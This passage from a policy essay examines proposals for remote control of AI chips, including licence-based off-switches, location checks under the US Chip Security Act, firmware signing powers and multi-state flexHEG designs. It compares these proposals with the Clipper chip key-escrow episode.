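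Part of Reber's statement condemns secret backdoors, which few researchers propose. Petrie's licensing designs are public, and owners would know about the licences because they would have to fetch them. The statement's argument about single points of failure does apply to Petrie's 2025 design, which puts thousands of locks on a chip but still lets a single authoriser refuse to open them.

Reber's warning about hackers is much stronger against stop orders than against expiring licences. If licences expire, a thief with the licence key can switch chips on but cannot use it to switch them off. To stop them, an attacker would have to disable the signing servers or the delivery route until the chips' current licences ran out, which could give operators days to respond. If chips obeyed a signed stop order, a thief with the signing key could immediately stop every chip within reach.

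Most of the machines on Reber's list would also fall outside current proposals. Supporters of the Chip Security Act stress that it covers data-centre chips, and the draft excludes consumer hardware and devices outside data centres, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. This reduces the danger but does not remove it, because a hospital may rent computing from a data centre.

### Cost, trust and future governments

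The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body for American chip companies, objects on broader grounds. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), published on 3 March, the association's president, John Neuffer, said that members oppose the diversion of their chips but cannot support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He warned that rushing costly, unproven features into law could undermine global trust in American chips.

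"Untested" is a fair description of off-switches. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that even CNAS, which proposed chips that need a licence to run, accepts that engineers would have to harden today's technology against sophisticated attempts to bypass it. "Untested" describes location checks less well, since a rudimentary version has already worked on H100s.

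The bill Neuffer opposed is mainly about location. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, points out that the text does not require a kill switch. Opponents worry about what might follow. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the bill would also have officials assess whether chips need further mechanisms, possibly including a kill switch.

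The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) raised the objection about trust before the bill existed. It argues that customers at home and abroad would fear that the US government could shut down their computing clusters unilaterally, and that American politicians would be outraged if a foreign government tried the same with products used in the United States. It would be hard to reassure foreign buyers by promising not to misuse the switch, because they have no vote on who runs the US government. CNAS suggests that countries with access to these chips would have to coordinate so that all the most advanced ones carried the mechanism. That would address competition from unrestricted chips, but only if the countries agreed.

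The civil-liberties argument does not depend on lost sales. Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, told the US Senate in 1996 that democracies occasionally elect very bad people, and that the wrong technical infrastructure could let such a government watch every move its opponents made. Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a history of the period, quotes this testimony. Zimmermann was talking about surveillance, but his argument also applies to a remote off-switch. An agency that can stop a smuggler's chips has the technical means to stop a university's or a newspaper's, and a later government could change the law that forbids it.

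The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, has opposed built-in government access since the 1990s, when it called storing keys with the government "key surrender". In 2015 it wrote that such backdoors are unnecessary, do not work and make everyone less safe. Like NVIDIA, it cites the Clipper chip as its example.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992 the American phone company AT&T announced a device that would encrypt telephone calls. The government feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, and the National Security Agency (NSA) quickly drew up an alternative. On 16 April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which offered strong encryption but let the government decrypt calls when it had legal authority. After the government promised to buy a significant number of Clipper devices, AT&T recalled its original device and sold one with the chip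 inside for over $1,000.

The system relied on *key escrow*, which means storing a copy of a secret key with a third party. Each chip had its own key. According to Denning and Smid's *Key Escrowing Today*, the government split the copy of each key into two parts and gave one to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and the other to a division of the Treasury. Both parts were needed to rebuild a key.

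1. The chip sent a short record along with each call. The record contained the chip's serial number and an encrypted copy of the key for that call.
2. Investigators intercepted the call and used a key common to all the chips to read the serial number.
3. They sent the serial number to both agencies, with a certification that the wiretap was lawful.
4. Each agency supplied its part. A special machine combined the two into the chip's key, recovered the key for the call and decrypted the conversation.

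In chip-licence terms, this was a 2-of-2 rule. Officers from both agencies had to attend when the factory programmed chips, but they could not program the chips or decrypt calls. These precautions would have made it hard for one corrupt official to listen in. They offered less protection against a president who wanted both parts, because both agencies belonged to the executive branch.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's own Bell Laboratories, discovered that the system did not reliably enforce the government's access. A user could keep the strong encryption while sending a record that was useless to investigators. The *New York Times* ran the story at the top of its front page. Denning and Smid replied that the method was too slow for live phone calls and that later devices would block repeated attempts. Both had a stake in the system, since Smid managed the escrow programme and Denning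 was an outside reviewer for the government.

The flaw Blaze found in Clipper let users evade government eavesdropping, but it did not let strangers listen to their calls. NVIDIA cites flaws that could have let "malicious parties" tamper with the system, which makes the episode sound more like a break-in than it was. For AI chips, the closest equivalent would be an owner running a chip without a valid licence. Clipper is therefore better evidence that the people such controls target may evade them than that hackers will take them over.

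In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) thinks that Clipper would have failed even with a sounder mechanism. The growing database of keys would have been a very attractive target. Clipper also required special hardware when software could encrypt messages for almost nothing. Only AT&T ever made a full product based on Clipper.

Other governments did not support the policy either. A 1993 industry survey found 143 foreign encryption products on the market, against 133 American ones, so foreign buyers had alternatives. In 1996 the administration offered to let trusted private companies hold the keys, but the European Commission rejected key escrow the following year. In 1997 a group of cryptographers warned that key escrow would mean "substantial sacrifices in security and greatly increased costs". The US government had given up on it by the end of the decade.

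Jarvis and Martin interviewed about a dozen people involved in the Clipper dispute and concluded that the deciding argument was that American technology companies would lose foreign customers. Stewart Baker, the NSA's top lawyer from 1992 to 1994, told them that "nobody looked too closely" at this claim. Baker thought that storing keys in each customer's country might have made the product acceptable. Another former NSA official gave more weight to court rulings against the encryption export rules. The sample is small, and Jarvis and Martin acknowledge that the participants may have been defending their own records. Still, the forecast that may have defeated Clipper apparently went untested, and the chip industry makes much the same forecast today.

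### How well the comparison fits

Most of the privacy case against Clipper does not apply to chip licensing, because Clipper gave the government access to what people said, while a licence controls only whether a chip runs. Someone who stole Clipper's escrowed keys could have decrypted private calls, including old recordings, but someone who steals a licence key learns nothing about the owner's data or models. Licensing would still tell a regulator how many chips an owner was using.

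A remote off-switch poses a greater reliability risk than Clipper did. If a licensing authority loses its keys, every chip that depends on it will stop working when its licence expires. If NIST and the Treasury had lost all their Clipper keys, investigators could not have decrypted calls, but the phones would still have worked. NVIDIA could have emphasized this difference more, since it supports the company's case better than the flaw Blaze found.

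People could also avoid Clipper by using other encryption, some of it free software. AI chips such as the H100 can't be downloaded, and few companies make them, so a mandate on those companies would be harder to avoid. How long that remains true depends on how good chips from countries without a mandate become. The Clipper comparison is strongest as a warning about customers and politics.

### The maker's existing power

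The main reply to all these critics is that a chip's maker still controls it without an off-switch, because the maker signs its firmware. *Ownership and Control of Firmware in Open Compute Project Devices* (Palmer, Visegrady and Osborne, 2018), a paper by three IBM researchers, defines a device's firmware owner as whoever controls which firmware may run on it. The firmware owner is often the manufacturer and need not be the person who bought the device.

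NVIDIA's promise that its GPUs have no kill switch describes the chips as they are now and does not limit what firmware the company could sign in future. Because the key that signs firmware overrides any key stored in it, NVIDIA could write a version that stops working after a week or waits for a licence, and an H100 would accept it as genuine.

An H100's owner has to install any new firmware and can refuse it, which gives critics of off-switches their strongest argument. If NVIDIA closed tomorrow, the chip would keep running on the firmware it already has, whereas a chip that needed licences would stop soon after its regulator disappeared.

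Owners have limited freedom to refuse updates. Makers use updates to fix security flaws, so refusing one may leave a known flaw unfixed. If an update combined a fix with a new restriction, the owner would have to accept both or neither. Owners may also be unable to tell what a signed update contains, and rollback protection may prevent them from returning to the earlier version. A company that rents chips in someone else's data centre may have no say over updates.

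### Adding the owner's signature

A stronger limit would make the chip require the owner's signature as well as the maker's. The CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification describes an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, including GPUs, that can require both signatures on its firmware.

How much this protects the owner depends on where the chip gets the owner's public key. A chip may store a fingerprint of that key in fuses, tiny parts that the factory or owner can set permanently. If the chip passes the fingerprint to Caliptra, Caliptra won't boot firmware that lacks a matching owner signature. These fuses are optional, and without them Caliptra takes the owner's key from the firmware file when the chip powers on, so whoever supplied the file also chose the key. Caliptra reports which key it used through attestation, but that helps the owner only if someone checks the report.

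The Open Compute Project, an industry group that Facebook, Intel and Rackspace founded to share data-centre designs, has written requirements that go further. Its *Hardware Secure Boot* requires that a device allow control to be transferred completely, for example by replacing the supplier's keys with the customer's. If a device needs both the supplier's and the customer's signatures, neither may override the other. Manufacturers must not keep master unlock keys, backdoor keys or recovery keys. A failed signature check must not leave the device permanently unusable.

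A later specification from the same organisation seems to conflict with the rule on master keys. Hillier and Zhang, both of NVIDIA, describe how buyers can add their own signature on top of the maker's. The buyer installs one public key to check firmware and can lock it in place with a second. The maker keeps an override for repairs. To use it, the maker signs a random number produced by the chip, which then erases the buyer's keys and trusts only the maker's again. A buyer can disable the override only if the maker offered that option. The CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer*, which applies the scheme to Caliptra, calls the override key the "Highest privilege key in the system".

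Without the override, buyers who lost their keys would be left with expensive chips they could not unlock. The override is hard to use remotely against an unwilling owner, because someone has to take a fresh number from the particular chip and return the signed answer, which the owner can prevent. But it shows that requiring a second signature does not necessarily give the buyer as much control as the maker. The table compares the arrangements.

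| Arrangement | Who must sign new firmware? | Can the maker change it alone? | What if the owner loses the key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's signature only | The maker | It can sign, but the owner normally installs | The owner has no key to lose |
| Both signatures, owner's key fingerprint in fuses | Maker and owner | No | Another key on the owner's list can sign |
| Both signatures, with a repair override | Maker and owner | Only after resetting that chip | The maker can reset the chip |
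| Both signatures, override disabled | Maker and owner | No | The chip may become unusable |
| Complete transfer | The owner | No | A spare key can sign, if the owner installed one |

The specifications show that owner signatures are feasible, but they do not change the H100s already in use, which need only NVIDIA's signature.

If updates needed the owner's signature, the owner could also refuse one that adds licensing to a chip already sold. If the chip arrived with licensing in its firmware, the owner could not remove it, because any replacement would need the maker's signature too. Older chips may have a loophole. Hillier and Zhang would let the owner set the minimum firmware version, and would reset it to the maker's baseline when ownership changes. Unless the maker had raised that baseline, a chip could perhaps return to firmware that predates the licence check. Petrie's hard-wired blocks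 would not have this loophole.

### Stolen and diverted chips

Without any off-switch, nobody can stop a chip that has reached the wrong hands. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers diverted 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5–7 billion, to China in 2024. The group has a reason to stress the problem because it campaigns for the Chip Security Act, but prosecutors have brought large cases since. In March 2026 the Justice Department announced that three people had plotted to send China 600 restricted NVIDIA chips worth $170 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. That is about $283,000 per chip, compared with $36,000 to $50,000 in the 2024 estimate, so the 600 may have been whole servers.

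Owner signatures would not solve this. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, another open design, requires the chip's maker or current owner to endorse a new owner's keys. This would stop a thief from taking over the firmware, but not from using the chip with the firmware already on it. A smuggler who bought the chips through a front company might be the registered owner anyway. Optional software fails because a smuggler would not turn it on.

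Opponents of the Chip Security Act would put more effort into ordinary enforcement. Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* recommends more money and staff for BIS, the US export-control bureau. Someone who rejects off-switches could also accept location checks, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund does. Either approach might catch more smugglers and deter others.

The outcome of the Clipper dispute gives some support for relying on ordinary law enforcement. Blaze notes that in the year before he wrote, American police encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretaps, and it never kept them from the evidence. They could get the same information in other ways, often from the computers at either end. A chip in a Chinese data centre is a harder case because US investigators cannot seize it. Without an off-switch, it would keep working even after they had arrested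 everyone who shipped it.

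## The case for a national authority that acts through the chip maker

Supporters of national control want the exporting country's government to decide whether a chip may run, and the chip maker to build and operate most of the system. For American chips, the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, would make the legal decision. The government could then act against a smuggled chip that its investigators cannot reach. The main attempt to legislate part of this is the US Chip Security Act, which on 9 December 2026 was part of the annual defence bill and awaiting final votes. The Act is weaker than many of its critics fear, because it would check where chips are but not stop them from running.

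### Why the exporting state

A national authority would need no treaty and no new agency. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already lets the Commerce Department decide who may buy an advanced AI chip, and the department's rules still apply after the chip leaves the United States. A company in Malaysia that bought chips under a US export licence may need further US permission to send them to another country (a re-export) or to hand them to another Malaysian company (an in-country transfer).

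BIS lacks a way to find out whether buyers obey. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, writes in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. BIS also has very few resources for ordinary detective work, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

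Responsibility would be easy to trace, because one official would answer for the decisions. In December 2026 the Senate Banking Committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). A company's chief executive can also face a subpoena, but voters and legislators have no say over how a company chooses its customers.

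Petrie argues that chip makers shouldn't make licence decisions because refusing a customer is bad publicity for them. That argument looks stronger after that hearing, at which senators questioned NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about sales to Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore. In the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, but acknowledged recent media reports of possible diversion. Even a company acting in good faith will probably give its large customers the benefit of the doubt if it has to judge them itself. Huang also accepted the division of labour that supporters of national control want, writing that "the U.S. government sets policy" and that NVIDIA's job is to comply.

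One agency can also act faster than several. If inspectors reported that a thousand chips had vanished, BIS could refuse the chips' next licences the same day without asking another government. Section 1762 of the 2018 Act also exempts export control from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the part that lets people challenge an agency's decisions in court. This helps BIS move quickly, but a buyer who thought BIS had wrongly stopped its chips would have few ways to contest the decision.

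Expiring licences would also widen the effect of each policy change. After years of restrictions, the US government now allows exports of NVIDIA's H200 chip to China case by case. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) think the H200 decision helps Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term. Today a reversal like this affects only future sales. If chips needed licences to run, the next reversal could also affect every chip already sold. Supporters would consider this an advantage, but foreign buyers would not.

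### What a smuggled chip would be worth

The most distinctive argument for a national off-switch is that it could make smuggling unprofitable. CNAS proposed renewable licences for chips in a 2024 report, and its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) explains why smuggling is so profitable. It counts 22 notable AI models developed exclusively in China by 2025, only two of which were trained on Chinese chips. American chips perform better, are easier to get in quantity and have more mature software. One smuggler reportedly handled an order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million.

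That is $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server. A buyer who expects to use the chip for several years may find this acceptable. But if the chip needed licences like the sample in Petrie's 2024 design, and arrived with one loaded and one spare, it would stop after about 13.6 days (326 hours). The buyer would have paid about $150 for each hour of use. Few people would pay that, so the smuggler would lose most customers even if the police never found a shipment.

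The calculation assumes that the regulator knows which chips to cut off, but these can be hard to identify. A smuggler who bought the chips through a front company could keep applying for licences in that company's name and easily forward them to China. The regulator would therefore also need inspections or location checks, which could reveal that the front company no longer had the chips.

### From a boot lock to a location check

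The Chip Security Act grew out of Representative Bill Foster's broader plan, which combined location checks with a lock to stop unlicensed chips from booting. Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, told Reuters in May 2025 that NVIDIA's chips already contained much of the tracking technology. Independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed.

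Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate that month. Eight House members from both parties introduced a House version on 15 May, and Foster is a cosponsor. The boot lock was no longer central to the proposal. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) describes the House bill as requiring technology that verifies a chip's location before export.

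Supporters also presented the checks as a way to sell more chips, with buyers accepting them in return for easier access. An amendment from the US House of Representatives (2025), dated 29 August, included a finding that better detection of smuggling could allow more flexible export controls, with "streamlined and larger shipments" to partner countries.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, despite the Semiconductor Industry Association's objections early that month. Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who introduced the House bill, credited both technical help from the Trump administration and feedback from industry, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

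Huizenga then tried a faster route into law, the annual National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so members try to attach other bills to it. On 28 June Huizenga's proposal appeared as the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). By mid-July the Senate's main package of amendments was also due to include the Chip Security Act, according to *Tech: Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026).

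Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the defence bill. His was the last approval needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act covers chipmaking equipment. Negotiators released the combined defence bill on 8 December with all three included. Congress was on track to pass the controls within days, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The bill was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December and then needed final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till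 Kina* (2026).

### What the June text would require

The June amendment sets out the scheme in detail, although negotiators may have changed its wording before December. It makes the Commerce Secretary the legal decision-maker. The Secretary must consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy on the main decisions but does not need their agreement.

| Time after enactment | What the Secretary must or may do |
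|---|---|
| 210 days | Must report to Congress on which mechanisms to propose |
| 270 days | Must publish proposed regulations |
| 1 year | Must issue the final rule and require a mechanism on exported chips |
| 2 years, then each year for three more | Must assess whether stronger mechanisms are needed |
| Up to 2 years after an assessment | May require the stronger mechanisms |

If the President signed the bill in late December 2026 with these deadlines, chips leaving the United States would need a mechanism by late December 2027. The last of the four assessments could apparently lead to new requirements as late as 2033.

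A "chip security mechanism" does not have to be part of the chip. The Secretary could accept periodic inspections at the buyer's site, or regular declarations from a company headquartered in the United States that keeps continuous and secure control of its chips. The Secretary could also accept location checks over the internet, or anything else that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip. Requirements may differ by region and by company, so an American cloud company might only have to sign declarations while a reseller in Southeast Asia has to run location checks.

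The choice matters because some of these options are easy to cheat. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so an owner who knew the date could move things before the inspectors arrived. Rehman is not a lawyer and was reading the March version, but the June definition also uses "periodic".

The Secretary's duty became looser between the two versions. The March text that Rehman quotes told the Secretary to require mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable", while the June text limits this to "the extent consistent with" the recommendations in the Secretary's own report to Congress. A Secretary who recommended only inspections and declarations could presumably satisfy the law without requiring any change to a chip.

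The Secretary could also waive any of the requirements after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis, although supporters of a national authority tend to stress its power to impose controls. The grounds for a waiver include an undue burden on American competitiveness, and the Secretary must also find that other export powers have failed to deal with competition from foreign chips without the mechanisms.

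### Who would build the checks and run the servers

The companies that design the chips would do most of the technical work. The June text is not meant to impose requirements on a company that only manufactures chips to someone else's design, so responsibility would fall on NVIDIA, which designs its chips, rather than on the company that makes them. The text also does not direct the Secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. The checks would probably come as software or firmware, and NVIDIA would have to sign the firmware.

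It is less clear who would have to report a problem. According to CSIS, the May 2025 bill would have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Under the June text, the final rule "may include" a duty to inform BIS, and the Secretary must first ask the public which categories of people the duty should cover.

The text also does not specify who would run the location checks. It refers only to "a trusted landmark server" and does not specify who has to trust it. The operator could be NVIDIA, BIS, a contractor or the chip's owner.

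CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, recommends locating chips by timing their replies to a central set of servers, and using physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compared methods by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they were, and timed replies did best. The servers also cost less than inspections as the number of chips grows. Other methods, such as inventory software, video inspections and asking owners to mail chips in, were less robust or less feasible.

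CSET would have a third party, certified by BIS, run both the landmark servers and the servers that collect the results. This would avoid the conflict of interest in having NVIDIA check on its own customers, and BIS's small staff would not have to run a worldwide network. The third party would still depend on NVIDIA for the public keys needed to check the chips' replies, unless somebody else kept a copy of the register. A complete list of powers would therefore need to name both the third party and NVIDIA.

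CSET says a single body should also know where each chip is supposed to be, even after several changes of owner. Otherwise, the duty to report might pass along with the chip, and a front company that sold its chips to a smuggler would be responsible for reporting itself. CSET suggests BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties for this role. It would let companies try different methods during a test period, after which BIS would decide whether to require one.

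### What happens after a failed check

Suppose a Malaysian data centre buys 1,000 chips under rules based on the June text, and the Secretary has chosen location checks and mandatory reporting. If 50 of those chips stop responding, the following might happen.

1. The server records that it cannot confirm where the 50 chips are.
2. The responsible company gets a reasonable time to find out why and repair any fault.
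3. If the checks still fail, the company informs BIS.
4. BIS investigates. It may demand information from anyone involved in designing, selling, guarding or transferring the chips.
5. If BIS finds a violation, it can use the penalties in the 2018 Act.

The 50 chips could keep working throughout. The duty to report would begin when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden destinations. A missing response could therefore count as a failure, and a smuggler could not escape notice by disconnecting the chips. But a missing response would not show where a chip had gone. Some unresponsive chips would have broken or lost their connection, and BIS would have to sort these from the stolen ones.

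This is why CSET treats location checks mainly as a source of leads. It concludes that they would help BIS and raise smugglers' costs, at a "feasible but non-trivial" cost, but warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. Senator Cotton's office similarly conceded in a March 2026 letter that no tool is foolproof. A lead is useful only if somebody follows it up, so the Act could disappoint its supporters if Congress required the reports without paying for more investigators.

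The June text would also leave some chips out. Its requirements apply when somebody exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A chip already abroad would not need a mechanism while it stayed with the same owner in the same place. The text does not direct the Secretary to apply the requirements to chips inside the United States, where a smuggler could buy one and ship it out illegally. NVIDIA might well put the same firmware on every chip, which would partly close this gap, but the text would not require it to.

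### Whether the Act bans kill switches

Under the Act's June wording, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing here would mean making a chip work only inside an approved area. This wording is weaker than the description by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill and writes that the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware.

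The June wording is a rule of construction, an instruction about how to interpret the rest of a law. It establishes that Commerce has no duty to require an off-switch, but leaves open whether Commerce may choose to require one. A ban would more naturally have read "the Secretary may not require".

Commerce could look for that permission in the rules on stronger mechanisms. The yearly assessments must cover ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips, and an off-switch is an obvious one. If the Secretary considers a stronger mechanism appropriate, the Secretary "may" require it but is not directed to.

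Supporters of the bill could reply that the same list covers consumer chips and chips inside the United States, which Congress presumably wanted to leave alone entirely. On that reading, Congress wanted to leave off-switches alone too. The Secretary would also have to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when designing the stronger mechanisms, and an off-switch could increase those risks.

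The narrower reading still seems better. Elsewhere in the section, the Secretary "shall require" a security mechanism on exported chips. Congress had good reason to clarify that this duty doesn't extend to kill switches, so the rule has a purpose even if it bans nothing.

Commerce might not need the Chip Security Act. Under another of the Act's rules of construction, the section does not direct the Secretary to limit any other enforcement authority in export-control law, and BIS can already attach conditions to permission to export. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes a BIS rule under which data-centre operators' special approved status depended on their ability to show that chips had not left the intended country. The rule named timed location checks as one way to show this. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the wider set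 of rules that had created this status, but this was a policy change, not a ruling that BIS lacked the power.

A future Secretary could try to use the same power to require expiring licences on chips for certain countries. Opponents would argue that the Chip Security Act shows that Congress disapproves of kill switches, and a court might agree. A foreign buyer therefore cannot assume that American law rules out an off-switch, although the Act does not create one.

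### What NVIDIA reportedly told Foster

Whether the Act is practical depends heavily on NVIDIA, which has revealed little about what its chips can do. In an interview MIT Technology Review published on 12 November 2026, Foster said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the bill's location requirements. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), which relays the interview, reports that their reaction when technical safeguards came up was "yeah, of course we can do this". The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, had publicly doubted this eight months earlier.

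This is one lawmaker's memory of private conversations, and he wants the bill to pass. Foster said the company never put anything in writing, and NVIDIA did not answer the magazine's request to confirm his account. But the claim fits other evidence, including the rudimentary location check that already works on H100s. Foster's account concerns location checks, so it does not support the idea that NVIDIA could easily build a secure off-switch.

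NVIDIA's public description of its monitoring product has also changed. When the company announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, it confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). A year later, Huang told the Senate that NVIDIA had deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". Unlike a legal requirement, Fleet Intelligence is optional for customers. Foster said he had not asked NVIDIA why it wasn't adopting the bill's tools voluntarily.

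A regulator in this position would have to rely on the company it regulates to explain what is possible. CSET's test period could help, because BIS would see several working systems before choosing one. Commerce could also hire its own engineers to try to defeat those systems.

### Which powers stay with the company

The table sets out the four powers under the June text and shows what would change if Commerce later required expiring licences like those in Petrie's 2024 design.

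| Power | Who decides under the June text? | Who has the technical ability? | What if Commerce added licences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | Nobody; Commerce permits the export, and the chip then runs without further permission | Nobody needs to sign anything | Commerce would sign licences, and the maker would deliver them |
| Suspend | Nobody; the section gives Commerce no way to stop a chip | The maker, if the owner installs firmware that stops the chip | Commerce could refuse to sign, or the maker could fail to deliver |
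| Update | Commerce sets the requirements for exported chips | The maker writes and signs the firmware | The same |
| Recover | Not specified, apart from time to repair a failed mechanism | The maker | The maker could install a new public key for Commerce |

Under the June text, the company holds every signing power in the table. Commerce can demand information, penalise a violation or refuse the next export, but it cannot produce a signature that an H100 would accept. If somebody stole NVIDIA's firmware key, Commerce would have to wait for NVIDIA to notice and repair the damage.

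Adding licences would give Commerce its own key, so the company could no longer decide alone which chips run in ordinary use. But the company's firmware key would still take precedence over Commerce's key, as in Petrie's 2024 design. Commerce could limit the company's power by having its own engineers inspect each firmware version before NVIDIA signed it, and by using attestation to confirm that chips ran the approved version. Designing the chip to require Commerce's signature on firmware as well, or hard-wiring Commerce's public key into it, would give stronger protection. The June text does not direct the Secretary to require either of these design changes.

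The company's position also gives it bargaining power. Mollman and Feldman report that Huang said President Trump telephoned him twice while he was briefly away from the top job at NVIDIA. Vice President Vance also offered to have officials reassure the company's board about Huang's return. These contacts show how much the government cares about who runs NVIDIA, though not that anyone relaxed a rule for it. That concern would make it harder for a Commerce Secretary to threaten the company with serious penalties if it was slow to sign an update.

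## The case for requiring several states to sign

A national authority would give one government the final say over chips in many other countries, and a rival power would avoid such chips if it could. National control would also do little to reassure rivals about how the country holding the key uses its own chips, since Commerce could license American data centres for any use it liked. Supporters of joint control therefore want chips whose rules no state can change alone. An *approver* is a state or bloc whose signature the chip requires before it accepts new rules.

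### A processor between the chip and the world

The fullest plan for joint control is flexHEG, a proposal to seal each AI chip in an enclosure with a processor that checks the chip's work. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the overview written for ARIA, a British government research agency, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue that the major powers might limit dangerous AI work if each could confirm that the others were doing the same. But it would be extremely hard to find an inspector whom all the powers would trust with their AI secrets, so Petrie and colleagues want the hardware to do the checking.

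The enclosure would contain a *guarantee processor* whose design anyone could examine. All of the AI chip's data and instructions would pass through this processor, which could encrypt them, block them or sign statements about them. Suppose a company trains a model on three devices. Each guarantee processor signs a receipt for the operations its chip contributed. One of them adds up the operations and signs a statement that training took fewer than an agreed limit. An outsider can check the statement without learning the exact total or anything else about the model.

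When the enclosure detects an attempt to open it, a circuit wipes the keys and can also ruin the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. This circuit is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

The processor can check a computation but can't determine its purpose, because a search for flaws in a computer system looks the same whether the user plans to repair the flaws or exploit them. Checking might also slow the chip down, and Ansari found no published work on how large the slowdown would be.

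Joint signatures protect a state only if the processor checks them, so the approvers would also have to trust its design and manufacture. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Onni Aarne and James Petrie recommend that experts from rival states review the design together and demand a reason for every choice. If two blocs still didn't trust each other, each could make its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and every device would contain both. The device would lock if their outputs differed, so neither bloc could use a backdoor in its own processor to escape the rules. However, such a backdoor might give either bloc an off-switch, because it could make the outputs differ on purpose.

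### What Dalrymple asked for

The original idea came from David Dalrymple, a researcher also known as davidad. Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*, a talk from February of that year, set out requirements that protect the owner as well as the authority:

- The hardware must never help an authority to spy on the owner's data or alter it in secret, whatever firmware arrives later.
- It must work without sending any data out of the building. New rules could arrive through a data diode, a link that carries data in one direction only.
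- The authority must be able to block certain computations, even if a foreign government secretly helps the owner. Anyone who breaks into the device should end up with a useless chip.
- The authority may block computations only under policies it has disclosed, with no secret lever for shutting an owner down.
- The authority must be able to change the policies quickly, "like every 10 minutes maybe", to respond to an AI catastrophe.
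- A quorum must be able to change the quorum. One state or a small group could then start the system, and others could join without new chips.
- An update must be able to rule out some future policies permanently, so that governments can make promises their successors can't break.

Updates every ten minutes would mean 144 a day. Governments can't negotiate that often, so software or a small duty team would have to do most of the signing, and most updates would presumably repeat the existing rules. Even fast signing wouldn't be enough in an emergency, because owners could block a new rule from reaching their chips until the old ones expired. So the rules would also have to expire about every ten minutes, and then a short break in the broadcast could stop every chip.

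Petrie and colleagues, with Dalrymple as a co-author, concluded in April 2025 that permanent limits on future rules are most likely not feasible in early versions. Somebody would have to define terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch" precisely enough for a machine to apply them, then put the definitions in a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could correct. Even if engineers managed this, the states that set the rules might choose not to accept the limits.

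### Every approver signs, and every update expires

Aarne and Petrie propose a simpler scheme:

1. New rules arrive as a firmware update, which every approver must sign. The factory puts the approvers' public keys into the guarantee processor during assembly.
2. Each update specifies its own lifetime, for example three months, and a clock in the device keeps track of it.
3. If the lifetime runs out before the owner installs a newer update, the device locks.
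4. If the approvers can't agree on new rules, a smaller group of them, such as a majority, can extend the life of the current update.

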